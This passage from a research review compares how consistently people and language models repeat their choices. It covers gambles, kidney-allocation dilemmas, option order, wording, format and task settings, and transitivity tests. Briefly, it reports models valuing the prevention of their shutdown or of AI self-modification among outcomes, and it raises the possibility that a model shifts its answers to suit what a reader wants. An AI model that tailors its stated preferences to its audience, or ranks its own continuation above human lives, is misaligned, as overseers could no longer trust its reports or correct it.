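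The 79.5 percent agreement after a week is also no lower than the 77 percent average for choices repeated within moments. The two figures come from different surveys, so comparing them doesn't cleanly isolate the effect of the delay. But if many people had changed their minds during the week, agreement should have been noticeably lower. The gamble experiments support this. In Spicer and colleagues' second experiment, agreement fell by less than a point for each additional block between two choices, and it made no further difference whether the choices were in the same session or on different days. In the experiment described in the previous section, people still repeated 74 percent of their choices between life stories after four weeks.

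### Choices between kidney patients

Moral choices might be more stable than choices between gambles or candidates, because people may have principles that settle them. Two related experiments tested this by asking people which of two patients should receive the only available kidney. Both report modal shares, or the corresponding shares of answers that deviate from a person's usual one. These measures make people look more consistent than repeat agreement would for the same answers.

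In *On The Stability of Moral Preferences*, Boerstler, Keswani and colleagues (2024) asked people to choose between two patients in 60 pairs per session, in up to ten sessions over two weeks. In their second, larger study, six of the pairs appeared twice in every session. The researchers designed three of these to be easy to agree on and three to divide people. Among the 52 participants who answered at least half of the questions, the average modal share (how often a person gave their most common answer to a pair) was 99.0 to 99.6 percent on the easy pairs and 85.8 to 87.9 percent on the divisive ones.

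If a person gives n answers to a pair and has a modal share of m, then:

repeat agreement = (n(m² + (1 − m)²) − 1) / (n − 1)

For example, someone who chooses the same patient 17 times out of 20 has a modal share of 85 percent but a repeat agreement of only 73 percent. Converting a group's average modal share to repeat agreement also requires knowing how much modal share varies between people. Boerstler and colleagues report a standard deviation of about 14 points on the divisive pairs, which gives an average repeat agreement of 77 to 82 percent. Participants were therefore about as consistent on divisive moral questions as people choosing between small gambles.

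Keswani and colleagues ran the larger experiment, with eight features per patient. Of the 1,410 participants, 404 passed every attention check and completed at least three sessions. On average, these 404 deviated from their usual answer 6 to 20 percent of the time, depending on the pair. They were probably more conscientious than the other participants, so the results may overstate how consistent people are in general.

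The extended version of the same paper lists the patients. In one of the easiest pairs, patient A would gain 15 years of life from the transplant and patient B only 10, but everything else favoured B. Patient B had two dependents to A's none, had waited seven years to A's one, and had no criminal record, while A had committed two serious crimes and was morbidly obese. In a harder pair, the patients were the same in four respects. One had three dependents and a normal weight, but had committed two crimes and had one drink a day. The other had no dependents and was obese, but didn't drink and had no criminal record.

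Keswani and colleagues give only averages, so their figures can be converted only to a range of repeat agreement. With six to ten answers per person, a deviation rate of 6 percent corresponds to a repeat agreement of 88 to 93 percent. A rate of 20 percent corresponds to 63 to 78 percent. Agreement is lowest if everyone is about equally inconsistent, and highest if some people never change their answer and others split theirs evenly.

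The table compares the experiments in terms of repeat agreement. The figures for kidney patients are conversions.

| Experiment | Choice | Time between answers | Repeat agreement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spicer and colleagues, first | Gambles | Within one session | 81% |
| Spicer and colleagues, second | Gambles | Up to a week | 76% |
| Hey | Gambles | Neighbouring rounds | 90% |
| Clayton and colleagues, eight experiments | Profiles | Moments | 73–81% |
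| Clayton and colleagues, later survey | Candidates | About a week | 80% |
| Boerstler and colleagues, divisive pairs | Kidney patients | Up to two weeks | 77–82% |
| Boerstler and colleagues, easy pairs | Kidney patients | Up to two weeks | 98–99% |
| Keswani and colleagues, least stable pair | Kidney patients | Up to two weeks | 63–78% |
| Keswani and colleagues, most stable pair | Kidney patients | Up to two weeks | 88–93% |

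### Do people's moral priorities drift?

A person who changes an answer may have started to weigh the patients differently, for example by caring more about dependents and less about past crimes. Both studies looked for such changes by comparing models fitted to each person's 60 answers in different sessions.

In Boerstler and colleagues' second study, two models of the same person agreed on about 80 to 83 percent of all possible pairs, depending on the type of model. Sixty answers aren't enough to determine a person's priorities exactly, so the models would differ somewhat even if the person never changed. The disagreement therefore doesn't show that people changed how they decided on nearly a fifth of the pairs.

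To estimate the size of this effect, the researchers simulated a decision-maker who always follows the same rule. The kidney goes to whoever has waited longer, with ties going to whoever has more elderly dependents, and so on through the list. Models fitted to different sessions of these simulated answers agreed only 89 percent of the time. A perfectly consistent decision-maker would therefore produce more than half of the disagreement seen between real people's models. The rest doesn't show that people's priorities changed, because random mistakes would also make the models differ.

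A better test is to compare sessions separated by different lengths of time. Random mistakes and a shortage of data should cause as much disagreement between sessions a day apart as a week apart, whereas drifting priorities should cause more disagreement as the gap grows. Keswani and colleagues found that the models agreed less when the sessions were further apart, but the correlation was only −0.12. Priorities seem to have drifted a little within two weeks, and most of the changed answers seem to have had other causes.

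The drift was clearest among the 153 participants whose answers and models were both in the less stable half of the sample. Keswani and colleagues trained a model on one session and used it to predict these people's later choices. Its predictions got worse with time for three of the four training sessions they tried.

Another 196 participants gave more stable answers and, on average, relied on fewer features as the sessions went on. This resembles the shift to simpler rules in the gamble experiments and is similarly hard to interpret, because the choices alone don't show what caused it. The researchers suggest that people may have grown tired and looked only at what mattered most to them, or may have worked out what they thought by making the choices. A hospital that wanted to follow their views should prefer the early answers in the first case and the later ones in the second.

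### Are people less consistent when the choice is hard?

The experiments seem to conflict on whether people change their answers more often on hard pairs. The gamble and kidney experiments suggest that they do, but Clayton and colleagues found almost no relation between agreement and what the profiles contained.

The kidney experiments provide the most direct evidence that people are less consistent on harder choices. In Boerstler and colleagues' second study, the same people had a repeat agreement of about 98 or 99 percent on the easy pairs and about 80 percent on the divisive ones. The amount of information doesn't explain the difference. The patients in one easy pair differed in all five features, as they did in every divisive pair, yet people still gave their usual answer 99 percent of the time. That pair was easy because four of the five differences favoured the same patient.

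A pair that divides people can still be easy for some of them. Someone who always puts dependents first, for example, will find many such pairs easy. Boerstler and colleagues therefore used each participant's choices to estimate how that person scored every patient. On the divisive pairs, people were more consistent when their own scores for the two patients were further apart (correlation 0.43). Keswani and colleagues found a similar relation in their larger sample.

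Part of the link between difficulty and inconsistency could be an artefact. If someone answers at random, their choices will be inconsistent, and a model of those choices will give all the patients similar scores, so every pair will look hard for that person. Boerstler and colleagues reduced this problem by scaling everyone's priorities to the same overall size, but they estimated the scores partly from the repeated choices whose stability they wanted to explain. Keswani and colleagues left the repeated choices out of their estimates, but don't mention scaling. Since each experiment avoids a weakness of the other, the link is probably real.

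People also took longer when they went against their usual choice. On one of the divisive pairs in Boerstler and colleagues' study, they took 13.7 seconds on average, compared with 9.1 seconds for their usual answer. This suggests that they were hesitating over a close decision, since people who were rushing would probably answer faster. Few of the changed answers can have been accidental, because participants were asked to confirm each choice and went back less than 2 percent of the time.

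The evidence from gambles is weaker. In Spicer and colleagues' first experiment, agreement was clearly higher when the two gambles differed more in expected value, but the effect was modest. If the researchers measured the difference in pounds, as seems likely, an extra pound, which is a large difference when the top prize is £5, would raise agreement from about 81 to 84 percent. In the second experiment, one statistical test detected an effect of expected value and another favoured no effect. Expected value may be a poor measure of difficulty for people who mostly want to avoid the lowest prize.

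Clayton and colleagues tested whether people were less consistent when choices were harder. They looked at profiles that combined features that don't usually go together, profiles with more or harder text, and pairs of very similar profiles. None of these made a systematic difference in realistic surveys. The researchers could change consistency only by constructing highly artificial profiles.

Second, they measured agreement separately for each of 48 pairs of news articles, with each article described by a source and a headline. They used two samples of people, about 50 per pair in the first and 100 in the second. If some pairs were harder than others, the same pairs should have had low agreement in both samples. The correlation in agreement between the samples was only 0.23, which could easily be due to chance.

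This test could have missed small differences between pairs. With so few people per pair, chance alone would typically move a pair's rate by six points in the first sample and four in the second. The correlation of 0.23 is about what a standard deviation of three points in the pairs' true rates would produce, and the data are also compatible with a standard deviation of about five. Three pairs had unusual rates in the first sample and five did in the second, including two that were unusual in both. An overlap of two or more would happen by chance only about 2.5 percent of the time.

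However, if agreement had varied as much across the pairs of news articles as it did across the pairs of kidney patients, near 99 percent on some and 80 percent on others, the test would have detected it. The results most likely conflict because the experiments covered different ranges of difficulty. Boerstler and colleagues deliberately wrote some pairs that almost everyone would find easy. A conjoint survey assigns features at random, so in most pairs each option has some advantage, and few pairs are easy for nearly everyone.

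Averaging over people also hides which pairs each person finds hard, because a pair that is hard for one person may be easy for another. Clayton and colleagues' results therefore don't show that a particular person is equally reliable on every pair.

Differences between people were much easier to detect. When Clayton and colleagues compared types of respondent instead of pairs of articles, the correlation between the two samples was 0.85. Younger, male and non-white respondents were often less consistent, although this varied between surveys. In Boerstler and colleagues' study, only 5 of the 52 participants were fully consistent on all six repeated pairs, while some split their answers evenly between the two patients on the divisive pairs.

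## How consistent are language models?

Language models nearly always make the same choice when given the same prompt twice, and in that narrow sense they are more consistent than people. Their choices change more often when the options appear in reverse order, when the answer format changes, or when the question comes up in the middle of another task. A consistency rate measured under one of these conditions poorly predicts the rate under the others.

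### The same prompt twice

*Critical Acclaim Orientation in Large Language Models* (August 2026) tested eight models by repeating each question ten times at temperature 0. Claude Haiku 4.5, Qwen2.5-Plus and Qwen2.5-Turbo never changed an answer in 400 calls each. The lowest modal share, meaning the average share of a question's ten answers that matched the most common one, was 0.959. At that level, two answers to the same question agree 92 to 95 percent of the time. Choosing at random between two options would give a modal share of about 0.62.

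In principle, answers should not change at this temperature, but tiny rounding differences in a provider's computers can change which answer the model gives when two are almost equally likely. The film study fits this explanation, since most of the changed answers involved films that the model rated about equally.

A perfect score on this test shows little more than that a computation is repeatable. The researchers also had each model rank 200 films five times, using 4,000 comparisons each time. Claude Haiku 4.5's five rankings agreed with one another least, with an average correlation of 0.831, and GPT-5.4 Nano's agreed most, with an average of 0.925. Forty comparisons per film can't determine a ranking exactly, so even a perfectly consistent model would have scored below 1. But each ranking used a different selection of pairs, with the films in random order, so the ranking test could detect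 inconsistencies that identical prompts would miss.

GPT-5.4's 92 to 94 percent agreement on the life stories in an earlier section was measured at temperature 1, where repeating identical prompts is more informative.

### Swapping the options

*Measuring the Inconsistency of Large Language Models in Preferential Ranking* (Zhao, Wang and Peng, 2024) tested five models at temperature 0 on 1,140 multiple-choice exam questions. Each question had four answers, and the models compared every pair in both orders. Order consistency ranged from 67 percent for GPT-4o to 83 percent for Qwen-1.5-110B. The models would probably have scored close to 100 percent if they had repeated each comparison in the same order.

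GPT-4o had the lowest order consistency of the five models, even though it ranked the correct answer first most often, on 84 percent of questions. This may be because only three of the six pairs for each question include the correct answer, while the other three contain two wrong answers. A model that always chose the correct answer over a wrong one, but chose between wrong answers by position, would be consistent on only 50 percent of pairs. GPT-4o's low rate may therefore mean that it had no preference between the wrong answers.

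More recent experiments used questions without correct answers. In *The silicon gaze*, Kerche, Zook and Graham (2026) had GPT-4o-mini compare countries, cities and neighbourhoods in 20.3 million queries. Trhlik and colleagues cite an order consistency of 97 percent for that study. In their own experiment with five models (June 2026), only about 80 percent of choices between countries stayed the same when the two options were swapped.

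| Model | Options | Order consistency |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini (Kerche and colleagues, 2026) | Places | 97% |
| Average of five models (Trhlik and colleagues, 2026) | Countries | about 80% |
| GPT-4.1 mini (Li, 2025) | Poems | 61% |
| Qwen-1.5-110B (Zhao and colleagues, 2024) | Exam answers | 83% |
| Llama-3-70B (same) | Exam answers | 77% |
| Qwen-1.5-72B (same) | Exam answers | 73% |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo (same) | Exam answers | 73% |
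| GPT-4o (same) | Exam answers | 67% |

The gap between 97 and 80 percent has several possible causes besides the choice of models. Kerche and colleagues included 197 countries and 311 questions, so many of their pairs may have been easy. Trhlik and colleagues used 15 countries, and four of their six questions were matters of taste, such as which country has cooler people. They also let the models write out their reasoning before choosing, while Kerche and colleagues required an immediate answer. A model's reasoning can differ each time, so some of the 20 percent of choices that changed might have changed even without a swap.

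Position effects are common, though they can be small. In *STONIC*, Chetvergov, Ukolov and colleagues (August 2026) found that an option's position changed how often the model chose it in all 17 model configurations they could test for this effect.

### Is it position or random error?

When order consistency is low, looking at which position the model picked can help distinguish a habit of choosing by position from random mistakes. Suppose a model changes its choice on 20 of 100 pairs when the options swap places. On each of those 20 pairs, it must have picked either the first option both times or the second option both times. Random mistakes produce these two patterns about equally often, so a split of 10 to 10 suggests random mistakes, while a split of 18 to 2 suggests a habit of choosing by position.

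This check fails if a model favours the first option in some pairs and the second in others, because the two biases can cancel out. Repeating the comparison in each order still separates order effects from random mistakes, because only random mistakes make a model's answers vary when the order stays the same.

Li used a more elaborate method that relies on rankings. In one of his experiments, GPT-4.1 mini compared every two of 100 famous short poems in both orders, and its choice changed on 39 percent of the pairs. If every answer had the same independent chance of being a mistake, that chance would be about 27 percent. Li's method gives a much lower figure:

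1. A poem gains a point for each poem that it beats in both orders and loses a point for each poem that beats it in both orders. Pairs with conflicting answers count as zero.
2. Without any mistakes, the 100 scores would be 99, 97, 95 and so on down to −99. Mistakes pull the scores towards zero.
3. Li simulated the scores for many possible error rates and chose the rate that best matched the real ones.

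An error rate of 13 percent gave the best match. When Li let the rate vary with position, it was 15.5 percent if the better poem came first and 10 percent if it came second, a slight lean towards the second poem.

However, an error rate of 13 percent would make the choice change on only about 23 percent of pairs, and it actually changed on 39 percent. The likely reason is that the model made more mistakes on some pairs than on others. The top poem beat 98 of the other 99 in both orders, for a score of 98. With an error rate of 13 percent in every pair, it would have scored about 73. GPT-4.1 mini was evidently very consistent about the top poem and must have been much less consistent about others.

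The inconsistency also wasn't very random. Li ran the experiment three times, and the share of pairs with conflicting answers was 39.01, 38.95 and 39.03 percent. If the conflicts had come from independent mistakes, the runs would typically have differed by about one percentage point. At Li's temperature of 0.1, the model probably gave the same answer for each arrangement of two poems nearly every time. The order of the poems therefore seems to have mattered a lot, even though neither position had a large advantage overall.

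Li repeated the analysis with six models and five kinds of text. Estimated error rates were between 20 and 50 percent for paragraphs of invented words or random English words. They were below 20 percent for slogans, poems and scientific abstracts, except when Gemini 2.5 Flash compared slogans or abstracts. This pattern is consistent with models being inconsistent mainly when the options seem about equally good to them.

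*Utility Engineering* (Mazeika, Yin et al., 2025) reports a similar pattern. On pairs where the models had no clear favourite, GPT-4o tended to choose the option labelled A, and Claude 3.5 Sonnet the one labelled B. The researchers interpret this as a way of expressing indifference when the prompt forces a choice. Their evidence is that averaging the answers from both orders made the models' other choices easier to predict. But averaging would also help if the letters simply biased close decisions, so this result doesn't show that the models were expressing indifference.

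### Changing the wording

The film study also tested three wordings of the question on Claude Sonnet 4.6, GPT-5.4, Mistral Large 3 and Qwen2.5-Plus, asking for the film they "prefer", the one they "like more" and the one "closer to your taste". For each model, the rankings from the three wordings had an average correlation between 0.84 and 0.88. Rankings from repeated runs with one wording correlated about as highly, so the rewording made little difference.

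A fourth wording asked which film the model would recommend to a general audience. The resulting rankings had a correlation of only about 0.3 with those from the other wordings. This shows that a small change of wording can change what a question asks. It isn't a sign of unstable preferences, since a person can love a slow black-and-white classic and still recommend something else to strangers.

Two rankings can be highly correlated and still imply opposite choices for many pairs. If the scores behind the rankings follow bell curves, a rank correlation of 0.85 means that about 17 percent of pairs change order. At a correlation of 0.96, about 9 percent do, and at 0.99, about 4 percent. Most of the reversed pairs will be options with similar scores.

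Mazeika and colleagues make the best-known case that models have consistent values. They gave 23 models forced choices between pairs of outcomes from a set of 500, which included receiving a kayak, a 10 percent fall in global poverty and a devastating asteroid impact. For most of their experiments, they ran each prompt ten times at temperature 1 and combined the answers from both orders of the options. They then fitted a version of Thurstone's model in which each outcome has its own average value, which they call its utility, and its own variance.

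If this model predicts choices well, a single scale of values can account for them. The predictions became more accurate as the language models became more capable. Cycles also became rarer, falling below 1 percent of the sampled triads for the largest models, compared with the 25 percent expected if each choice were made by coin flip.

These results are good partly because the outcomes vary so much. A model that dislikes catastrophes will rank the asteroid below the kayak every time, and a cycle is unlikely among three outcomes of very different value. Options that differ only slightly are a harder test. *Incoherent Values?*, a preprint, describes a model that prefers A+ to A, A to B, and B to A+. If A+ is a slightly improved version of A, the model must have treated A and A+ very differently when comparing them with B. The preprint concludes that language models are still some way from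 being fully coherent.

Mazeika and colleagues tested whether the utilities of GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini stayed similar when the prompt changed. They translated the questions into six other languages, added typos, rephrased the question, replaced A and B with labels such as Red and Blue, and put long software engineering texts before the question. The new utilities correlated strongly with the original ones. Changing the temperature made even less difference, with correlations above 0.99. This is good evidence that the broad ranking doesn't depend on one wording of the prompt, but many pairs of outcomes with similar utilities could still switch order.

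Li's results suggest that how inconsistent models are also depends on the prompt. Li tried leaving out the type of text, giving the prompt in Chinese, and removing the instruction to act as an expert. On average, each change raised or lowered the share of conflicting answers by 24 to 30 percent of its original value. GPT-4.1 mini became less consistent with all three changes, while Gemini 2.5 Flash became more consistent with two of them.

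### Changing the answer format

Anthropic has published the pairwise preferences of its Claude models in system cards, the technical reports that accompany new models. For the Claude 4 system card (2025), its researchers had Claude Opus 4 choose between possible tasks. *Do LLMs Have Stable Preferences?* (Gambee, 2026) reports that the model's strongest preference was to avoid harmful tasks, such as engineering a deadly virus. Opus 4 had weaker preferences for easy tasks and for tasks that let it write whatever it liked.

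In March 2026, Gambee reported a similar experiment with GPT-5 mini and Claude Haiku 4.5. The options were ten tasks from the system card, five Opus 4 had preferred most and five it had preferred least, plus "Do nothing" and "Do anything you like". In one format, the models could answer freely in up to 1,000 tokens, and another model identified which task they had chosen, if any. In the other, they had to select one of the two tasks. Gambee fitted a Bradley–Terry model to the choices and set the rating of "Do nothing" to zero.

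Each task's rating had the same sign in both formats, but the sizes of the ratings often differed substantially. A rating's size reflects how reliably a model chooses the task. In a Bradley–Terry model, a task with a rating of 1 is chosen over doing nothing 73 percent of the time, so two repeats of the choice agree 61 percent of the time. A task with a rating of 3 is chosen 95 percent of the time, and repeats agree 91 percent of the time. The two formats could therefore show the same preference between a task and doing nothing but give very different estimates of how consistent that preference is.

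Refusals explain part of the difference. When the models could answer freely, they often refused to choose between two harmful tasks, so the ratings for those tasks rest on few choices. Claude Haiku 4.5 once declined both options and described them as requests designed to test whether it would cooperate. The other format would have recorded a preference for one of them. Gambee also suggests that answering freely gives a model more room to reason before it chooses.

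Gambee then offered the models sequences of two tasks. A sequence's rating generally rose with the sum of its two tasks' ratings, but not always. Claude Haiku 4.5 rated doing nothing below many single tasks but above sequences of those tasks. That could still be a coherent preference, since someone may enjoy one task and find two too many. But it means ratings of single tasks don't reliably predict choices between larger amounts of work.

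Chetvergov and colleagues compared formats that differ even more: models' ratings of single responses, their forced choices between conflicting responses, and their spontaneous answers to the same kinds of situation. The full experiment covered 5,144 situations and 35 model configurations. Of the 17 configurations with usable data on behaviour, only 10 kept the same relation between what they endorsed and what they chose across all four collections of situations. Ratings corresponded more closely to forced choices than to spontaneous answers.

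All 17 configurations preferred their own earlier answers to alternatives that the researchers supplied. This could reflect strong consistency, or the models may favour text that resembles their own writing. Researchers could separate the two explanations by having another model rewrite all the answers in the same style before offering the choice.

Forced choices seem to produce more orderly results than questionnaires. Tosato, Helbling and colleagues (2026), in *Persistent Instability in LLM's Personality Measurements*, found that answers to personality questionnaires remained unstable across models of different sizes. Answers were about as unstable on questionnaires adapted for language models as on those written for people. Mazeika and colleagues, by contrast, found that larger models were more consistent in their pairwise choices. One possible reason for the difference is that a model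 can compare two options without deciding what a 4 out of 5 means. Another is that Mazeika and colleagues averaged many answers before measuring consistency, which removes much of the noise.

### Changing the task

Trhlik and colleagues varied the purpose of a question, which rewording leaves the same. They gave five models either no task or one of four writing tasks, such as a school essay or a video script. For each task, they added one line at the top of the prompt to introduce it and another after the options to tell the model to reason within it. The models made more than 1.2 million choices.

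The first experiment used the 15 countries, which form 105 pairs. The six questions were the four matters of taste, which country is more democratic, and which has a higher life expectancy. The models answered each question 20 times per order in every setting. For each model and question, the researchers compared the five settings two at a time, testing whether the choices differed across all the country pairs. With five models, six questions and ten pairs of settings, this gave 300 tests.

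Overall, 37 percent of the tests found a significant difference, ranging from 15 of 60 for Llama-3.1-8B to 33 of 60 for Claude Sonnet 4.6. Chance alone would produce about 3 in 60. The tests used only order-consistent choices, so a simple position habit doesn't explain the differences.

Each test used thousands of choices, so even a small difference can be significant. It is more informative to compare how often each kind of change produced a significant difference. For Llama-3.3-70B, a new setting did so in 22 of 60 tests (37 percent), rewording the prompt in 3 of 30 (10 percent), and changing the temperature in 8 of 150 (5 percent). The setting therefore mattered more than the wording, and changing the temperature produced no more significant differences than expected by chance.

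Some shifts went in the same direction in all five models. On matters of taste, each model favoured countries in the Global North most when it had no writing task and countries in the Global South most when writing the video script, relative to its own average. The gap between the two groups' average ranks moved by 1.9 places out of 15. Averaging more answers would reduce random variation, but it wouldn't remove a shift like this. The shift also means that the plain prompt used in most preference research isn't a neutral midpoint.

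Adapting to the setting may be reasonable on matters of taste, but not on factual questions, whose answers don't depend on the setting. Choices on factual questions also differed between settings in 31 percent of tests. Claude Sonnet 4.6's choices about which country is more democratic differed significantly in 8 of 10 comparisons between settings, and its choices about life expectancy in 6 of 10.

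### How much do a model's values change?

In a second experiment, Trhlik and colleagues repeated part of Mazeika and colleagues' work in the same five settings. They used 50 outcomes, including deaths averted in seven world regions, gains and debts of various sizes, animals saved, and a model's shutdown prevented. Every model compared all 1,225 pairs ten times in each order and setting.

The broad ranking barely changed between settings, with an average correlation of 0.96, because the models nearly always put saving lives above receiving money and receiving money above debt. But on average across the models, 61 percent of outcomes changed rank significantly between at least two settings. These changes were concentrated among similar outcomes, such as deaths averted in different regions. A developer can therefore rely on the plain prompt to learn whether a model prefers a cure for Alzheimer's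 disease to nuclear war, but not whether it values people in different regions equally.

The researchers also measured "exchange rates", the utility of one outcome divided by that of another, with the utility of "no change" set to zero. For a typical pair of outcomes, the largest exchange rate across the five settings was 2.47 times the smallest.

| Model | Country tests with a significant difference (of 60) | Outcomes that changed rank | Typical change in exchange rate |
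|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 15 | 44% | 1.69 times |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 22 | 60% | 2.15 times |
| Qwen3-30B | 21 | 70% | 2.33 times |
| Mistral Small 4 | 20 | 60% | 2.49 times |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 33 | 70% | 3.68 times |

The 2.47 figure probably makes the models look somewhat less stable than they are. It compares the two most extreme of five settings, while two settings differed on average by a factor of 1.55. Random variation would also create a gap between the largest and smallest ratios even if the researchers had used the same setting five times. Ratios are especially unstable when the outcome in the denominator has a utility near zero, which may be why a tenth of the pairs changed by a factor of about 22 or more. When the researchers used gains of $1 million and $100 million as the denominators, the value of a human life still changed by a factor of 1.89.

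These ratios differ from the exchange rates in Mazeika and colleagues' paper, which count how many units of one thing a model would trade for another. Their most quoted example is that GPT-4o would trade roughly ten American lives for one Japanese life. To calculate such rates, they fitted a curve to the utility of saving N lives in each country:

U(N) = a ln N + b

With a curve like this, a small difference in utility can correspond to a large difference in the number of lives. Suppose that saving ten times as many lives raises utility by 0.5 in both countries, and that one Japanese life scores 0.5 more than one American life. The model will then trade ten American lives for one Japanese life. If a different writing task halves the gap to 0.25, the rate falls to about three to one. The exchange rate could therefore change a lot between settings even if the utilities changed only moderately.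 Trhlik and colleagues didn't test GPT-4o, so it is unknown whether its ten-to-one rate would hold in other settings.

The example from Claude Sonnet 4.6 is more direct because it depends only on rank. When writing a school essay, the model ranked preventing AI self-modification above preventing one death for six of the seven regions. It did so for two regions in the video script and for none in the other three settings. A researcher who tested only the school essay might have thought this ranking typical, even though it doesn't appear with the plain prompt.

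### Are more capable models less consistent?

Mazeika and colleagues found that more capable models have more coherent preferences, but in Trhlik and colleagues' data, Claude Sonnet 4.6's preferences changed most between settings and those of Llama-3.1-8B, the smallest model, changed least. These findings are compatible because a capable model may follow a clear ranking within each setting and also adapt more to the setting. The tests also detect a shift more easily in a model whose answers vary little at random, which could exaggerate the difference between the two models. Five models are also too few to establish a trend.

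When a model's choices change with the setting, its own ranking may have changed, or it may have kept one ranking and adjusted its answers to what it predicts the reader wants. A third possibility is that it has several rankings and the prompt affects which one it uses. *Multiple latent orderings better predict language model preferences* tests this idea by varying both the order of the options and the wording. Trhlik and colleagues leave the cause of the change open. One way to investigate would be to ask the model, in each setting, to make its own choice and to predict the reader's. If its choices changed only in settings where its predictions also changed, that would suggest it was adjusting to its audience.

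A model's choices can also depend on who is asking. Trhlik and colleagues cite Anthropic's system card for Claude Mythos Preview (April 2026), which reported that the model's pairwise preferences shifted substantially depending on who asked and how. Those tests covered one family of models and a narrow set of questions about model welfare. But people might take a model's answers to these questions as evidence of its wishes, and it is difficult to satisfy wishes that change with the person asking.

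## Are inconsistent choices errors, indifference or competing preferences?

A person who picks the safer gamble today and the riskier one tomorrow may have made a mistake, may value the two equally, or may want different things on different days. Experiments with gambles provide evidence for all three. Language models' choices don't fit the simplest model of error, in which each option has one score and the noise is the same for every choice. It is less clear that competing rankings are the reason.

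### One ranking with errors

Suppose a respondent has a single ranking and sometimes answers against it by mistake. As long as mistakes are rarer than correct answers in every pair, the respondent will usually choose the higher-ranked option. Someone who usually picks A over B and B over C should therefore usually pick A over C. This condition is *weak stochastic transitivity*, where "stochastic" means that it concerns probabilities rather than single choices. *Models for Paired Comparison Data* (2012) lists it with two stricter versions. If the respondent picks A over B and B over C at least half the time each, then the probability of picking A over C must be:

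- at least 0.5 (weak)
- at least the smaller of the other two probabilities (moderate)
- at least the larger of the other two probabilities (strong)

If a respondent picks A over B 80 percent of the time and B over C 70 percent of the time, weak stochastic transitivity requires them to pick A over C at least 50 percent of the time, moderate at least 70 percent and strong at least 80 percent.

The strong version holds in any model that gives each option one score and adds independent noise with the same distribution for every option. In such a model, the probability of choosing A over B depends only on the gap between their scores. It is 0.5 when the gap is zero and never falls as the gap grows. The proof is short:

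1. A beats B at least half the time, so A's score is at least as high as B's. In the same way, B's score is at least as high as C's.
2. The gap between A and C is the sum of the other two gaps, so it is at least as large as either.
3. A larger gap never lowers the probability, so A beats C at least as often as A beats B or B beats C.

The Bradley–Terry model and the simplest form of Thurstone's model both work this way.

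A respondent with one ranking can still violate strong stochastic transitivity if some pairs are harder to compare than others. Suppose the respondent ranks A above B and B above C, but chooses wrongly 10 percent of the time between A and B, 10 percent between B and C, and 30 percent between A and C. They then pick the higher-ranked option 90, 90 and 70 percent of the time, but strong stochastic transitivity requires the last figure to be at least 90. Birnbaum (2021), in *Testing Transitivity of Preference in Individuals*, gives another example. A person picks Rome over Paris half the time and always prefers Rome plus a dollar to Rome alone, but still picks Rome plus a dollar over Paris only half the time, where strong stochastic transitivity requires 100 percent.

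Violations of the strong version therefore rule out the simple scoring models, but not a single ranking with uneven errors. Only a cycle in the respondent's usual choices would rule out such a ranking.

### Did Tversky's students have cyclical preferences?

Tversky tested for such cycles by giving each of his eight students all ten pairs of the five gambles 20 times. He concluded that some students violated weak stochastic transitivity by more than chance could explain. The student described in the first section, for example, usually chose the gamble with the larger prize when the two were neighbours, but did so only 15 percent of the time when choosing between the two gambles at the extremes.

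Regenwetter, Dana and Davis-Stober (2011), in *Transitivity of Preferences*, reply that a person can produce these cycles without ever having a cyclical preference. In their example, a student notices that his advisor prefers the alumni center to the library two thirds of the time, the library to the coffee shop two thirds of the time, and the coffee shop to the alumni center two thirds of the time. The advisor explains that she always picks the place nearest to where she is teaching:

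| Day | Nearest | Next | Farthest |
|---|---|---|---|
| Monday | Alumni center | Library | Coffee shop |
| Wednesday | Library | Coffee shop | Alumni center |
| Friday | Coffee shop | Alumni center | Library |

This is Condorcet's voting paradox with days in place of voters. The advisor's choices are transitive within each day, but over the whole week they violate weak stochastic transitivity.

Even a mixture of rankings can't produce every pattern of choices. No ranking can put A over B, B over C and C over A all at once, so each ranking agrees with at most two of these three statements. The average over any mixture of rankings can't exceed two either:

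P(A over B) + P(B over C) + P(C over A) ≤ 2

This is the *triangle inequality*. The advisor's three probabilities add up to exactly 2, so a mixture of rankings can explain them. Regenwetter and colleagues compare her with another advisor who picks A over B and B over C each 90 percent of the time, but A over C only 70 percent of the time. No mixture of rankings can produce his choices without errors, because the sum is 0.9 + 0.9 + 0.3 = 2.1, which is above the limit of 2, even though his choices look more orderly than hers.

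A mixture of rankings also comes close to explaining the choices of Tversky's student. If he took the larger prize about 80 percent of the time in each of the four neighbouring pairs, a mixture would require him to take it at least 20 percent of the time when choosing between the two end options. That would be 4 times out of 20. He took it 3 times, and chance could easily explain the difference. Regenwetter and colleagues re-examined Tversky's data along with more than 20 other studies of people and animals. In the data they tested, violations of the triangle inequality were about as common as chance alone would produce.

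*Measuring Stochastic Rationality* (Ok and Tserenjigmid, 2023) combines Tversky's eight students with 18 people from a later replication. Twelve of the 26 satisfied weak stochastic transitivity. Of the 14 who violated it, four made choices that fit a mixture of rankings and ten did not. However, these counts use the raw percentages without allowing for chance. A person who was indifferent between all five gambles would usually fail the test of weak stochastic transitivity, because 20 coin flips per pair rarely produce majorities that form a ranking. Such a person would rarely fail the triangle inequality, but someone with one ranking and an error rate of 10 percent often would. That person's three probabilities would add up to 1.9 on average, close enough to the limit of 2 for chance to push at least one set of three gambles over it. The raw counts therefore don't show how many of the ten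 had real cycles.

Other replications of Tversky's experiment have also cast doubt on his conclusion. *Risky decision making* cites three in which few individuals showed the pattern he reported. But failing to find cycles doesn't prove that there are none. *A Likelihood-Ratio Test for Verifying Weak Stochastic Transitivity* (2026) notes that researchers usually start by assuming transitivity and look for evidence against it, so a small experiment can easily miss a violation.

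Explaining choices as a mixture of rankings may preserve transitivity, but it doesn't make the preferences stable. Ok and Tserenjigmid imagine a politician who argues as a republican or a socialist depending on a coin toss. The politician's views are orderly at every moment, but few people would call them consistent. The advisor is easier to defend because her ranking depends on where she is, and she would choose the same place every Monday.

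### Separating slips from real cycles

Birnbaum argues that choice percentages can't settle the question, however many times the experimenter repeats each pair. The supposedly impossible advisor, with 90, 90 and 70 percent, could have one ranking and make mistakes at the uneven rates described earlier. Cyclical preferences can also produce percentages that look consistent. Suppose a person prefers A to B, B to C and C to A a third of the time, has the reverse cycle another third, and has the ranking A, B, C the rest of the time. The person picks A over B, B over C and A over C two thirds of the time each, which satisfies both weak stochastic transitivity and the triangle inequality, even though their preferences are cyclical two thirds of the time.

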